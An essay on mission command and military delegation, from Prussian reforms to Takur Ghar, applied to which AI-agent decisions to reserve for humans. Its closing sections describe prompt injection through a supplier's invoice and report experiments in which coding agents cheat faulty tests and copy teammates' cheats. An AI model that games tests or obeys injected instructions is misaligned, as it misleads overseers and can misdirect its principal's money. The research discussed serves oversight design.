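# Which decisions to reserve for humans when AI agents run most of an operation

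## What mission command is and why it bears on AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools to take actions, such as sending payments or changing software. An organisation that hands most of an operation to agents must decide which choices to leave to people. Armies have long faced a similar problem, because no general can make every decision on a battlefield. One of their answers is mission command, in which superiors set the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates choose the method.

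Suppose an online retailer runs on agents that take 10,000 actions a day, such as issuing refunds, ordering from suppliers, changing prices and releasing software. Two managers oversee them, and each can spare two hours a day for review. If they tried to review every action, they would have less than a second and a half for each. At three minutes per action, they could review 80, or 0.8% of the total. Working harder would not let them review everything, so unless they choose which actions to review, they will end up reviewing whatever is at the top of the queue.

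The retailer is the agents' *principal*, the person or organization that an agent acts for and that answers for the result. A *reserved decision* is a choice that only a human may make. An *approval gate* is a point where an agent must wait for a person's approval before it acts. Approval gates are the usual way to enforce reserved decisions, but they do not guarantee that a human makes the decision, since a manager who approves 400 proposals in an hour is hardly deciding each one.

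People use "human oversight" for several arrangements that differ in what happens when the human is busy. If a manager must approve each refund, an unread request stays unpaid. If the manager only watches refunds and can stop them, a refund goes out when nobody is watching. If the manager audits refunds afterwards, the money has already left, and the manager can only try to recover it and correct whatever produced the mistake. Only approval reserves the decision for the manager. Watching gives the manager a veto, which is only as useful as the time between the agent announcing an action and the action becoming irreversible. Auditing lets managers learn from mistakes, and they can reduce the work as much as they like by checking a smaller sample. Most managers will want all three, in proportions that shift. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reported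 Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank's remark that the command is constantly refining its human oversight of AI.

### Prussian origins

The main modern statement of mission command is the US Army's manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019). It traces the idea to the German *Auftragstaktik* (roughly, "mission tactics") and to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806, which the manual misdates to 1809. According to the manual, the reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better if they had the authority to act on what they saw. The manual includes Helmuth von Moltke among these reformers, but he was a small child at the time of Jena and became chief of the Prussian general staff only in 1857.

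The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, dates the idea to 1858 and treats the post-Jena reforms as only a starting point. That year, Prince William became regent and put Albrecht von Roon in charge of reorganising the army, and a cabinet order in December warned superiors against intervening too early in their subordinates' work. The historian Jörg Muth, in The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, traces the idea to the seventeenth century, but he also singles out 1858 as the year Moltke first put it into words as a system. Moltke was appalled at how much paper officers used to give orders in the staff's war games, and objected that an order should contain only what the subordinate cannot work out alone.

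Moltke had two reasons for issuing few orders. First, no plan holds with any certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and each large battle creates a new situation that nobody could have written orders for. Second, he thought the benefit of constant personal intervention was "largely illusory", because commanders who intervene take over other people's work, spoil it, and pile up more tasks than they can finish.

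Technology has since weakened the argument for delegating because of distance and delay. Stahel recounts that German officers argued between the world wars over whether radio had removed much of the need for independence. An agent can report to a manager in milliseconds, so slow communication is not a reason for the retailer to delegate. Moltke's point about capacity still holds, because somebody still has to find time to read messages that arrive at once.

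The drill regulations of 1888 made the approach official. A battalion commander was to fight by giving missions to the companies, and to override a company's officers only when an obvious misunderstanding or mistake threatened to take the battle in the wrong direction. Opponents, known as normal-tacticians, wanted binding standard procedures because they feared that an attack that depended on massed, coordinated fire would fail if every officer improvised. The dispute lasted until the regulations of 1906. Their worry was reasonable, and it reappears in current US doctrine as a reason for tighter control.

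Historians disagree about how consistently the German army practised mission command. Muth, in The Strategy Bridge, credits *Auftragstaktik* with giving German officers the upper hand in most tactical battles of the Second World War. Jonathan Boff, in Task & Purpose's *Don't Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, calls it a fiction above the lowest levels of the army of 1914 to 1918. Late in that war, General Ludendorff, at supreme headquarters, was telling front-line divisions where to place individual anti-tank batteries. Rickard (2022), in *The Full Will of the Commander*, argues that German commanders in the Second World War also kept more control than the popular account suggests. Stahel draws on Marco Sigg's study of three divisions from that war, which found that independent action was the exception at the tactical level, while senior generals often went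 well beyond their orders out of ambition and rivalry. Sigg's divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front, so they may not represent the whole army. Still, German victories look like poor evidence that delegation works, and it is safer to treat mission command as a set of design ideas than as a proven method.

Boff argues that the German army pretended to itself that it delegated, so subordinate commanders never knew quite where their authority ended. For a designer, this account of the harm is more useful than the debate over who practised mission command. A retailer that tells its AI agents they can decide freely and then overrides them case by case would create the same uncertainty.

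### Western adoption and the current manual

Western armies adopted the idea slowly. Nelsen, in *Auftragstaktik*, notes that commentators linked the "mission orders" of the US Army's 1982 and 1986 field manuals to the German concept, which in Nelsen's view means far more than a style of order. British and Canadian doctrine embraced mission command in the 1990s and 2000s. By 2012 the US Army was using the phrase for a philosophy, a staff function and the computer systems that supported it. Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, explain that the 2019 revision was meant to end this confusion. It restored "command and control" as the general term and defined mission command as the Army's approach to it. Under this definition, a commander who uses mission command is still exercising control.

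The 2019 edition appears to be still in force. A US Army War College article, *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, cites it as current doctrine. *ARCH CDA CANON ADP CROSSWALK*, an unofficial March 2026 draft from the US Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF) Operational Data Team, still lists the edition of 31 July 2019. In the War College article, AI condenses information for human commanders, whereas the retailer's agents act as subordinates.

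The US Army builds mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commanders and subordinates must be good at their jobs, trust one another, and understand the situation and the operation's purpose in much the same way. The commander states an intent and issues mission orders, which stress the result and leave the method open. Subordinates must use disciplined initiative, departing from a plan that no longer fits while staying within the commander's intent. The commander accepts some risk for their sake. A manager could quickly write an intent for an AI agent, but trust that grows out of shared hardship is harder to supply.

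Mission command depends mostly on the commander's intent. The Army defines this as a clear and concise statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants, one that helps subordinates get the desired results "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Planners use the intent to choose between courses of action, and once the operation starts, it sets the limits of subordinates' initiative. For refunds, the retailer's intent might be that honest customers get their money quickly and fraudulent claims go unpaid. If a courier strike then delays thousands of parcels and no instruction covers the case, the agent can reason from that intent.

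### Delegation and levels of control

The manual's premise is that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in combat, or could keep up with the number of them. Much the same is true of the retailer's managers. Commanders therefore delegate authority according to their judgement of a subordinate's capabilities and experience. The Army also requires them to identify the decisions they cannot delegate, so working out which decisions to reserve is part of delegating.

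Commanders can delegate authority, but they remain solely responsible for what their subordinates do with it. Subordinates answer to the commander for how they use that authority. If a pricing agent sells 3,000 televisions at a tenth of their value, the retailer cannot blame the agent. Taken too literally, though, this principle undermines delegation. The US Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) warns that commanders who take the blame for things reasonably beyond their control will protect themselves by centralising and withholding authority. A manager who expects a reprimand for every bad refund will want to approve every refund, but there isn't time for that. It makes more sense to hold managers accountable for where they set the limits and how they checked them.

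The US Army expects commanders to constantly reassess how tightly they control subordinates. Commanders should allow as much freedom as acceptable risk permits, and the Army's manual lists factors they should consider. Some concern the task, including the level of risk, the legal and ethical ambiguity, the rules of engagement, and how much synchronization the operation needs. Others concern the people, including their training, cohesion, trust in one another and shared understanding. An air assault or a river crossing calls for central control because it depends on many units acting at the right moment. Central control is not needed in the same way for a pursuit, where too much coordination may cause units to miss opportunities.

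The retailer's decisions differ in the same way. A refund depends on almost nothing else, but a software release that changes the checkout page an hour before the pricing agent starts a sale depends on a good deal, and someone should be looking at both the release and the sale. The list doesn't weight its factors, so a commander can't use it to tell how much training makes up for how much risk. The Army treats the whole matter as part of the "art of command". A manager can use the list as a set of questions to ask about each kind of action, but has to find the answers elsewhere.

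The US Air Force is more specific about when to withhold authority. Commanders may do so to reduce strategic risk, to preserve resources, or because subordinates lack the ability, knowledge, information or awareness to decide. Some work, such as nuclear operations, needs so much consistency that decentralised execution hardly suits it. The Air Force also warns that withholding authority slows the response and may raise the risk on the ground when events move fast or communications fail. Likewise, when a reserved decision waits eleven hours for a manager to wake up, the delay is a disadvantage even if the manager then decides well.

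### The rule of 1905

Much of mission command was already present in an older rule about what an order should contain. Under the US Army's field regulations of 1905, in a passage the 2019 manual reprints, an order should not intrude on matters that belong to the subordinate. It should contain "everything which is beyond the independent authority of the ...". If an order would take long to arrive, or the officer writing it could not foresee the circumstances, he was to avoid detail, stress the objective and leave the means open. The idea appeared earlier in Germany. Martin Samuels opens a chapter on the German general staff's directive command with a passage very close to this advice, and Moltke's remark of 1858 is clearly related.

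The differences in wording change what an order must contain. Moltke's test is what the subordinate can work out, a 1939 version of the American rule uses what the subordinate must *know* to carry out the mission, and the 1905 test is what the subordinate may decide. Suppose a customer has returned forty parcels this year. A capable agent can estimate whether that customer is worth keeping, so by Moltke's test an order need not mention the matter. But whether the agent may close the customer's account depends on its authority, however capable it is. As agents improve, their orders would shrink towards nothing under Moltke's test but not under the 1905 test, because greater ability does not change the limits the principal has set on their authority.

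The rule is therefore already a theory of reserved decisions, because applying it requires dividing all the decisions an operation will need between the subordinate and the superior. The order leaves out the subordinate's decisions. The superior makes the rest, either in the order itself or later, which for an agent means at an approval gate. The word "everything" means that no decision can be left unassigned. If the retailer has never said who may close accounts, an agent with access to the account system may one day close one without any person having decided that it could. The words "nothing more" keep the superior from making decisions that should be left to the subordinate. A manager who dictates the phrasing of refund emails uses scarce time and ties the agent to a method chosen before the facts came in.

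The rule does not specify which decisions a subordinate may make. In 1905 it hardly needed to, because captains already knew roughly what they could decide from rank, regulations and custom. An AI agent starts without that guidance. Until its principal specifies what it may do, it is limited only by what its tools allow.

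## Six cases of delegated authority, 1864 to 2002

Commanders have rank, regulations and custom to guide them, yet they have divided decisions with their subordinates in very different ways, sometimes within the same week. Six operations between 1864 and 2002 show some of those divisions and their results. Delegation went well in three. In two, it upset a plan or helped to lose a campaign. In the last, a distant headquarters took control from an officer who could see the battlefield.

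### Delegation that went well

In March 1864 Ulysses S. Grant took command of all the Union armies in the American Civil War. He wanted them to attack together so the Confederates could not move troops from a quiet front to a threatened one. On 4 April he sent William T. Sherman, who commanded in the West, a letter the US Army now reprints as a model. Sherman was to attack Joseph E. Johnston's army in Georgia, break it up, and push as far as he could into the country behind it, damaging whatever supported the Confederate war effort. Grant declined to lay down a plan of campaign and left Sherman "free to execute" the work in his own way, but asked to see his plan as early as possible.

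*The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant* gives a fuller text, in which Grant also told Sherman what other Union forces would do, including that one general would lead ten or twelve thousand men out of Beverly, Virginia. Grant decided the objective, the timing and the division of work between the armies himself, and he described enough of the whole plan for Sherman to see where his own part fitted.

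Sherman answered on 10 April with a specific plan. He promised not to let side issues draw him away from Johnston, and to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. His answer was a *brief-back*, in which a subordinate explains their plan before starting so that any misunderstanding shows. If Sherman had read Grant's letter as permission to raid Georgia and leave Johnston's army alone, Grant would have found out weeks before anyone marched.

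Grant delegated even though he could reach Sherman by telegraph. They were exchanging telegrams that same week, and a message sent late one evening could arrive by the following afternoon. But Sherman knew his own army and the country in front of it better than Grant did, while Grant knew what the other armies were doing. Even this model case fell short of its first objective. Sherman took Atlanta in September, but he never broke up the army facing him, which fought on until George Thomas wrecked it at Nashville in December.

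Grant gave much less discretion to George Meade, who commanded the Army of the Potomac in Virginia. Grant recalls that when he wrote to Meade on 9 April, he had not yet decided whether to go around the enemy's right flank or the left. He kept that decision for himself, and he planned to travel with Meade's army, where he could see much of what Meade saw. Within a single week, Grant chose loose control where his subordinate knew more and closer control where he would be present himself.

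Unlike Sherman, who could write back to check that he had understood, most of the American paratroopers who dropped on Sicily on the night of 9 July 1943 could not consult anyone. According to the US Army's manual, winds of up to 40 knots blew the force of 3,400 far from its drop zones. It was meant to form a buffer ahead of the troops landing from the sea. Groups of a few men attacked what they found rather than spend hours trying to regroup. They cut communication lines, blocked roads and ambushed patrols. One force, at a fraction of its planned strength, took 16 pillboxes that controlled key roads. The most exaggerated German reports put the number of attackers at ten times the real figure, and some defenders surrendered to much smaller groups.

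Nobody had meant to delegate this much. The commanders had lost contact, so they contributed only the training they had given and the purpose they had explained beforehand. Each group knew more about its own surroundings than any headquarters did, but almost nothing about the other groups. The case shows that people who know the purpose can do useful work without orders. Because central control was not available, we can't tell whether they did better without it.

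The manual also overstates what the little groups achieved. It credits the success of the operation "in large part" to them, although two Allied armies had landed by sea and the fighting lasted until 17 August. It mentions heavy losses without a figure, and its acknowledgements credit a popular web article about the "little groups of paratroopers". The worst loss in the air came two nights after the first drop, when Allied gunners on ships and on shore mistook transports bringing more paratroopers for enemy bombers. They shot down 23 of 144 aircraft, and more than 200 paratroopers were dead, wounded or missing. Commanders had sent warnings, but some gunners either did not receive them or fired anyway. Like the little groups, the gunners were acting on their own judgement and for the right purpose, but a shared purpose is not enough to coordinate people who don't know about one another.

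When David Marquet took command of the nuclear submarine USS *Santa Fe* in 1999, he had spent a year preparing for a different boat, so his crew knew the *Santa Fe* better than he did. In his memoir, *Turn the Ship Around!* (2012), he describes a drill in which he ordered a speed that the boat's backup motor did not have. The officer on watch knew this but passed on the order anyway, because the captain had given it. Marquet responded by giving far fewer orders. His officers had to tell him what they intended to do and why it was safe, and he normally answered "very well".

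Marquet reportedly kept only the order to fire weapons, because firing could kill people and he thought the responsibility should be his. His officers could aim a torpedo as well as he could, so greater knowledge was not the reason. He could still stop many other actions, since he heard about most important ones before they happened, and everyone on board had to follow the Navy's rules for running a reactor. He mainly handed over the job of working out what to do next.

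By Marquet's account, the *Santa Fe* went from one of the worst-rated submarines in the fleet to one of the best, and unusually many of its officers went on to commands of their own. He is the main source for these claims and has since made a career of teaching the method. A boat with a very poor record would also probably have improved somewhat under any competent new captain. The drill is better evidence than the ratings because it shows how a crew trained to obey can carry out an order it knows to be wrong.

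### Delegation that cost dearly

On 6 August 1870, early in the Franco-Prussian War, Helmuth von Moltke wanted to hold the French near the river Saar while his armies closed up for a combined attack some days later. General Georg von Kameke's division crossed the river that morning. Kameke believed the French were withdrawing, and his corps commander had told him to use his own judgement, so he attacked the heights at Spicheren, which a whole French corps was holding.

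Other Prussian commanders heard the guns and marched towards them without waiting for orders. Enough arrived to save Kameke. French divisions a few miles away failed to arrive in time, and the French withdrew in the evening. The Germans lost about 4,900 men and the French about 4,100, many of them prisoners. The battle also pushed the French back before Moltke's armies were in position to trap them.

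Historians can use Spicheren to argue for or against initiative, because initiative both caused the trouble and rescued the situation. Kameke was nearest to the enemy and had misjudged what was in front of him. Moltke, much further back, better understood what an early battle would spoil. In his history of the war, Moltke calmly wrote that nobody had expected the battle, but that a tactical victory seldom fails to fit a strategic plan. That was easier to say after winning the war. The remaining lesson is fairly modest. Kameke needed to know what the other armies were waiting for, as Sherman had, and telling him to use his own judgement did not give him that information.

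Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke, directed the German armies that invaded France in 1914. By early September a gap had opened between his First and Second Armies near the river Marne. He was in Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from First Army, and wireless messages took eight hours or more to get through. On 8 September he sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, an intelligence officer on his staff, to visit five armies by car, a round trip of some 400 miles.

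Moltke gave Hentsch his instructions orally, and the surviving versions differ. *The Hentsch Inquiry* (Edmonds, 2024), an article first published in 1922, sets out two of them. A 1917 army inquiry found that Hentsch was to bring back a clear picture of the situation and, if the right wing had already begun to move back, to direct the movement so that the gap closed. Hentsch himself wrote that he could order the whole army to retreat "in case of necessity". His own version let him judge when to use his authority, whereas the inquiry's made his power to direct a retreat depend on an event that other people could check.

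Early on 9 September the commander of Second Army, Karl von Bülow, decided independently to withdraw behind the Marne. Hentsch, who had spent the night at Bülow's headquarters, agreed with him. Hentsch then drove to First Army, discussed the situation with its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, and ordered a retreat in the name of the Supreme Command. The inquiry cleared Hentsch because a withdrawal had already begun when he gave the order. It left historians to decide whether the retreat had been necessary.

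Many Germans went on blaming Hentsch. According to the blog post *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), the German official history devotes about fifty pages to his mission and, without its usual restraint, makes every German unit seem about to break through when he appears. Peyton March, the US Army's chief of staff, was amazed that senior commanders had obeyed "a perfectly unknown lieutenant colonel". Edmonds's evidence makes their obedience much less surprising. Hentsch had served under Kuhl, the army staffs knew him well, and by a custom dating from 1870 such liaison officers could explain orders and even issue them in the chief's name. A few days before the retreat, Hentsch had told First Army that it could take its time over an order to turn and face Paris, and Kuhl accepted that as authority to keep pressing south.

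The retreat ended Germany's hope of beating France quickly. Some historians, HistoryNet reports, suggest that Germany had lost the whole war by that September, though there are many rival explanations, including Moltke's transfer of two corps to the east. Hentsch may well have been right. He had visited five headquarters in two days and probably had a wider view than anyone else, while Moltke, in Luxembourg, had no clear idea of the battle. But Kuhl had to decide whether to obey a visitor whose powers he could not look up, and nobody could settle afterwards what those powers had been. Authority this large should have been in writing, whether or not the retreat was right.

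### Control from a distance

By 2002 a general could watch a battle live from another country. That March, American forces were fighting al-Qaeda in the Shah-i-Kot valley in eastern Afghanistan. Before dawn on the 4th, a helicopter tried to land a reconnaissance team, mostly Navy SEALs, on top of Takur Ghar, a mountain of about 10,000 feet overlooking the valley. Fighters in snow-covered bunkers opened fire. Petty Officer Neil Roberts fell from the ramp as the damaged helicopter pulled away.

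The local commander, Lieutenant Colonel Pete Blaber, was in a vehicle within sight of the mountain. He quickly worked out that Roberts must be the only American up there, and he wanted a gunship to hit parts of the mountain to give Roberts a chance to escape. The gunship's crew held their fire because they could not tell whether other Americans were near him. Blaber's superior, Brigadier General Greg Trebon, then moved control of the fight to a staff on an island off Oman, more than 1,000 miles away. In *Pitfalls of Technology*, Milani (2003) drew on an investigation he had led in Afghanistan and concluded that the decision to move control rested mainly on video from a Predator drone, which the staff on the island could watch but Blaber could not.

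The drone video was less useful than it seemed. The drone began sending live pictures of the peak only almost an hour and a half after Roberts fell, and Milani compares their sharpness to about 20/200 vision, which counts as legal blindness in the United States. Viewers in other headquarters saw a man moving towards a bunker and took him for Roberts. A general believed he had seen three men capture and execute Roberts. The forensic evidence showed that Roberts had died earlier and that the man near the bunker was an enemy soldier wearing trousers from Roberts's pack.

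In 2003, after months of work on the same footage, Milani still could not say who had been firing from the bunker. One possibility was John Chapman, an airman whom the SEALs had left for dead when they went back for Roberts. In 2015, after Air Force analysts had measured how slowly Chapman's body lost heat, Milani added a note that Chapman had probably survived and kept fighting.

Control had already been transferred before these misreadings, so they did not cause the transfer. The radios did more direct harm. The staff in Oman depended on satellite sets that Trebon knew to be unreliable. They told a rescue force of Rangers to land away from the peak, but the instruction got lost or garbled, and the leading helicopter flew to where the enemy had already hit two others. Three Rangers and a crewman died within minutes, and an airman died of his wounds later in the day. Including Roberts and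 Chapman, seven Americans died.

Milani argues that Blaber would have insisted on a different landing place and could have given the order himself over a more reliable line-of-sight radio. At a review on 20 May 2002, Trebon conceded that it would probably have been better to leave Blaber in control. The Department of Defense's *Executive Summary of the Battle of Takur Ghar* (2002), released four days later, attributes the missed instruction to faulty communications equipment and does not mention the transfer of control.

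Takur Ghar is only partly a case against distant headquarters, because the men on the spot made the decision that led to the ambush. The SEAL team had originally planned to land lower down and climb for about four hours. Delays left too little darkness for that, and the team leader asked to postpone the mission by a day. His parent headquarters neither approved nor refused, but reminded him how much the observation post mattered. He and the aircrew then chose to land on the peak itself, against a basic rule of reconnaissance. They did so partly because they too trusted pictures taken from the air, from which a gunship crew had reported the peak clear. Blaber did not know about the change because the team leader had not gone through him.

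In *Not A Good Day To Die*, a lecture on the battle, Naylor adds that the chain of command was confused from the start. He also criticises Trebon for refusing to send rescue helicopters in daylight, although the platoon leader on the peak and a team watching it both reported that the landing zone was secure. Some of those who were there think the wounded airman died because of the wait. Trebon had a serious reason to refuse, since every helicopter that had flown to the peak had come under heavy fire.

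| Case | Delegated | Kept above | Who knew more | Result | Surviving lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and Sherman, 1864 | Method | Objective, timing, sight of the plan | Sherman on Georgia, Grant on the war | Atlanta fell, the opposing army escaped | Leave the method free and ask for a brief-back |
| Sicily, 1943 | Everything, by accident | Nothing once contact was lost | Each group, about its own area | Useful confusion, heavy losses | Purpose guides isolated groups but doesn't coordinate them |
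| USS *Santa Fe*, from 1999 | Working out most actions | Firing weapons, plus a veto | The crew | Better ratings, by the captain's account | Some decisions stay with a person on moral grounds |
| Spicheren, 1870 | Whether to attack | The wider plan | Neither, fully | Costly victory, plan upset | The nearest person can be wrong |
| Hentsch, 1914 | Power to direct a retreat, in disputed terms | Unclear | Probably Hentsch | Retreat from the Marne | Put large powers in writing |
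| Takur Ghar, 2002 | Little, after the transfer | Control of the rescue | Blaber | Seven dead | Live video is not the same as understanding |

### What chosen cases can prove

Armies pick the examples in their manuals to teach a doctrine they have already adopted. Grant's letter to Sherman suits that purpose better than his letter to Meade. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) object to the US Army's appeal to the "patterns of military history" as "a misleading simplification". The Army's 2019 manual repeats the sentence they criticised.

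Hill and Niemi's counter-examples start with the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple, which worked because the men kept formation and did not make their own decisions. Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus brought massed musket fire under tighter control and often won as a result. George Custer had a free hand at the Little Bighorn and lost. Hill and Niemi conclude that central and dispersed control have both worked, depending on the technology and the operation. The phalanx is a rather weak guide to decisions that call for judgement, because spearmen made few of them. But the general point stands, and a manual teaching central control could also be filled with successful examples.

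Knowing how a case ended also distorts people's judgment of it. Had French reinforcements reached Spicheren first, Kameke would have made the same decision on the same information, and it would probably be a textbook example of recklessness. Milani begins his study with a warning from the historian C.V. Wedgwood that we know the end of a story before we consider its beginning. It is fairer to judge each person by what they could have known at the time. Grant's letter easily holds up by that standard. Hentsch deserves a better reputation than he has, and Kameke deserves less credit than his victory brought him. Trebon's decision still looks poor, because he knew about the satellite radios before he relied on them.

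The cases also differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what caused the results. The fighting around Takur Ghar allows a comparison within a single operation, which holds more things constant. According to Naylor, General Hagenbeck, who commanded the conventional troops, was close to pulling his whole force out of the valley on the first day. Blaber was not in his chain of command but advised strongly against it, because his three small teams were on high ground and directing air strikes that were killing many of the enemy. Hagenbeck followed his advice, withdrew only the troops pinned down in the south, and reinforced the north. Less than two days later, Trebon took control away from Blaber in the same valley, with much worse results. This is better evidence than a comparison of Sherman with Hentsch, but it covers only two decisions, and Naylor plainly admires Blaber.

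The six cases cannot show how often delegation works, because nobody has counted the delegated decisions in these wars that turned out well and were forgotten, or the times when a superior stepped in and quietly prevented a mistake. One case is enough, however, to show that a general rule has exceptions. Spicheren is an exception to the rule that the person nearest the problem understands it best, and Takur Ghar to the rule that whoever has the most data does.

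Hill and Niemi propose a more flexible rule. The decision should go to whoever can make the best choice in time to affect the outcome, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far from the battle. They distinguish awareness (knowing what is happening) from understanding (knowing why and what to do about it). They would give subordinates more control when decisions come fast and communication is poor, and less when a mistake could have grave strategic consequences.

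It is hard to know in advance who understands best. Trebon could have cited this rule, because he moved control to the people he thought could see the battle better. He had no check on that judgment, although Blaber's satellite radio was working and Trebon's staff could have asked Blaber what he knew before they took over.

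## How far lessons about officers apply to AI agents

In all six cases, the subordinates were people whom an army or navy had trained, usually for years. Mission command has always depended on who the subordinates are. The US Marine Corps wrote in 1996 (quoted in NDU Press, 2017) that the choice between detailed orders and broad missions depends on the task, the enemy and, "perhaps most of all, the qualities of our people". AI agents lack some of those qualities and have others that no officer has had.

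### The case for the comparison

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue for treating military robots as subordinates. They object to "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons that they take to mean an operator directly oversees a machine and can step in. Such control needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam, and it sacrifices the speed that made the machine useful. They would rather extend mission command to the machine and keep a human accountable for the result.

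They illustrate this with an invented story. A wounded soldier needs surgery, helicopters cannot come, and a commander entrusts the casualty to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that runs partly under trees. The order prioritizes concealment over speed. It also sets two reporting triggers: the vehicle must contact the commander if the risk of detection rises or if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle gives a brief-back and leaves.

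On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down and tells the commander. Slowing down adds 2 or 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the intent was to save the casualty, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway round.

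Hepworth and colleagues conclude that five of the six principles they examine suit machines, with some qualifications, and that mutual trust does not. Robert Bunker, who assessed the same six in 2020, had given an unqualified yes only to risk acceptance. The story is weak support for the more favorable assessment, since Hepworth and colleagues wrote its ending themselves. It shows what good initiative would look like, but not that a real machine would display it. The order also doesn't specify whether the vehicle must wait for an answer, so a machine that followed it just as faithfully could have stopped at the tree while the soldier died.

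Cody Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, describes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) how he commands dozens of agents that run on computers in his basement and hunt for underpriced AI hardware. They keep working within his intent when he is out of reach. He says he failed at giving them intent, refined it and eventually learned how. He gives no error rate, admits that nobody audits him, and loses only his own money when an agent fails. Still, his experience suggests that even a trained officer has to learn how to give intent to an agent.

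### Competence, trust, understanding and accountability

Armies can judge competence roughly by rank and record, because an officer who can plan a river crossing can almost certainly read a map. Models are less consistent. Nichols cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task rated at 30 hours, but failed both attempts at a task rated at ten seconds, which a much older model had managed. A principal therefore can't assume an agent that handles hard decisions well will also handle easy ones, and has to check each kind of task separately.

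A commander can come to trust an AI agent, but the agent does not trust the commander in return. Hepworth and colleagues think this one-way trust may be enough within set limits, and they are probably right. Human subordinates need to trust their superiors because a captain who expects punishment for an honest mistake will avoid risks. That reason doesn't apply to an agent, which has no career to protect.

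The commander's side of the relationship is harder to get right. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) cites a survey of troops who direct air strikes. They saw drones as riskier than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. Experience may have corrected a prejudice or simply made people comfortable, and a principal can tell which only from a record of results.

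Shared understanding comes largely from shared training. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, note that soldiers study the same cases and rehearse together, so a short order can rely on a lot of unspoken knowledge. They think a soldier could give intent to a machine only if it had the same reference points, and they want the US Army to build an inventory of these as data. A language model has probably read about more battles than any captain, but it lacks local knowledge, which somebody has to write down. For example, it wouldn't know that the retailer never cancels orders with one small supplier because that supplier once rescued its Christmas season.

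An agent's misunderstanding can be hard to see. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that reorders priorities mid-operation. It may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the new list of priorities looks the same either way.

Agents may also obey instructions hidden in documents they were only meant to read, because a language model receives both orders and information as text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For instance, a supplier's invoice could contain a line telling the purchasing agent to pay a different bank account. Richard and colleagues warn that checking a document's format does not make it safe. This kind of deception rarely works on officers. An officer who captures an enemy letter saying "withdraw at once" would not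 treat it as an order. Officers can also be wrong about whose orders count, as Kuhl may have been when he obeyed Hentsch, but Hentsch had to appear in person.

Accountability is the condition that agents clearly fail to meet. Nichols notes that tasks can pass down a chain of agents but answerability cannot. An army can retrain, relieve or punish an officer. It can withdraw an agent, but the agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. Hepworth and colleagues reply that people always make the decisions that lead to a machine being deployed, so somebody is always responsible. Somebody can therefore be blamed, but accountability also serves to make subordinates careful beforehand. With agents, the principal has to get that care from training, limits on tools, and checks.

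### Testing, replay and copies

After an agent makes a mistake, a principal can recreate the situation, change one line of the order and run it again. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested 20,111 agents in 17 experiments, and some of the groups differed by only one label or sentence. Nobody could have sent Hentsch out a thousand times with slightly different instructions to find out which wording worked. A principal can also check more quickly how an agent understands an order. Grant waited six days for Sherman's plan, but an agent can give a brief-back in seconds.

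Richard and colleagues explain why testing an agent many times justifies less confidence than one might expect. Each step an agent takes depends on the one before, so a small early difference can lead to a very different outcome. An agent that keeps a memory also changes as it works, so last month's test results may no longer apply, even if nobody has updated the software. Vaid notes that a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour, and puts more weight on the experiments that changed the labels.

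Copies of a model also tend to fail alike. If each of ten officers has a one-in-twenty chance of misreading an order, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten misread it is about one in ten trillion. If ten copies of one model had the same error rate but always made the same mistake together, the chance would be one in twenty. The average number of misreadings is the same in both cases, but when the copies misread an order, they all do, and none of them is left to notice. Real copies fall somewhere between these two cases because their runs vary. But Nichols points out that fixing one flaw in a model can also repair every copy.

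### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work together influence one another as well. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

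Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether each submission was accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even while the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, the statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

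Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against copying. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and a method that works, while a rejected cheat still shows them the method. Warnings from an honest teammate helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% did if it was already marked as accepted.

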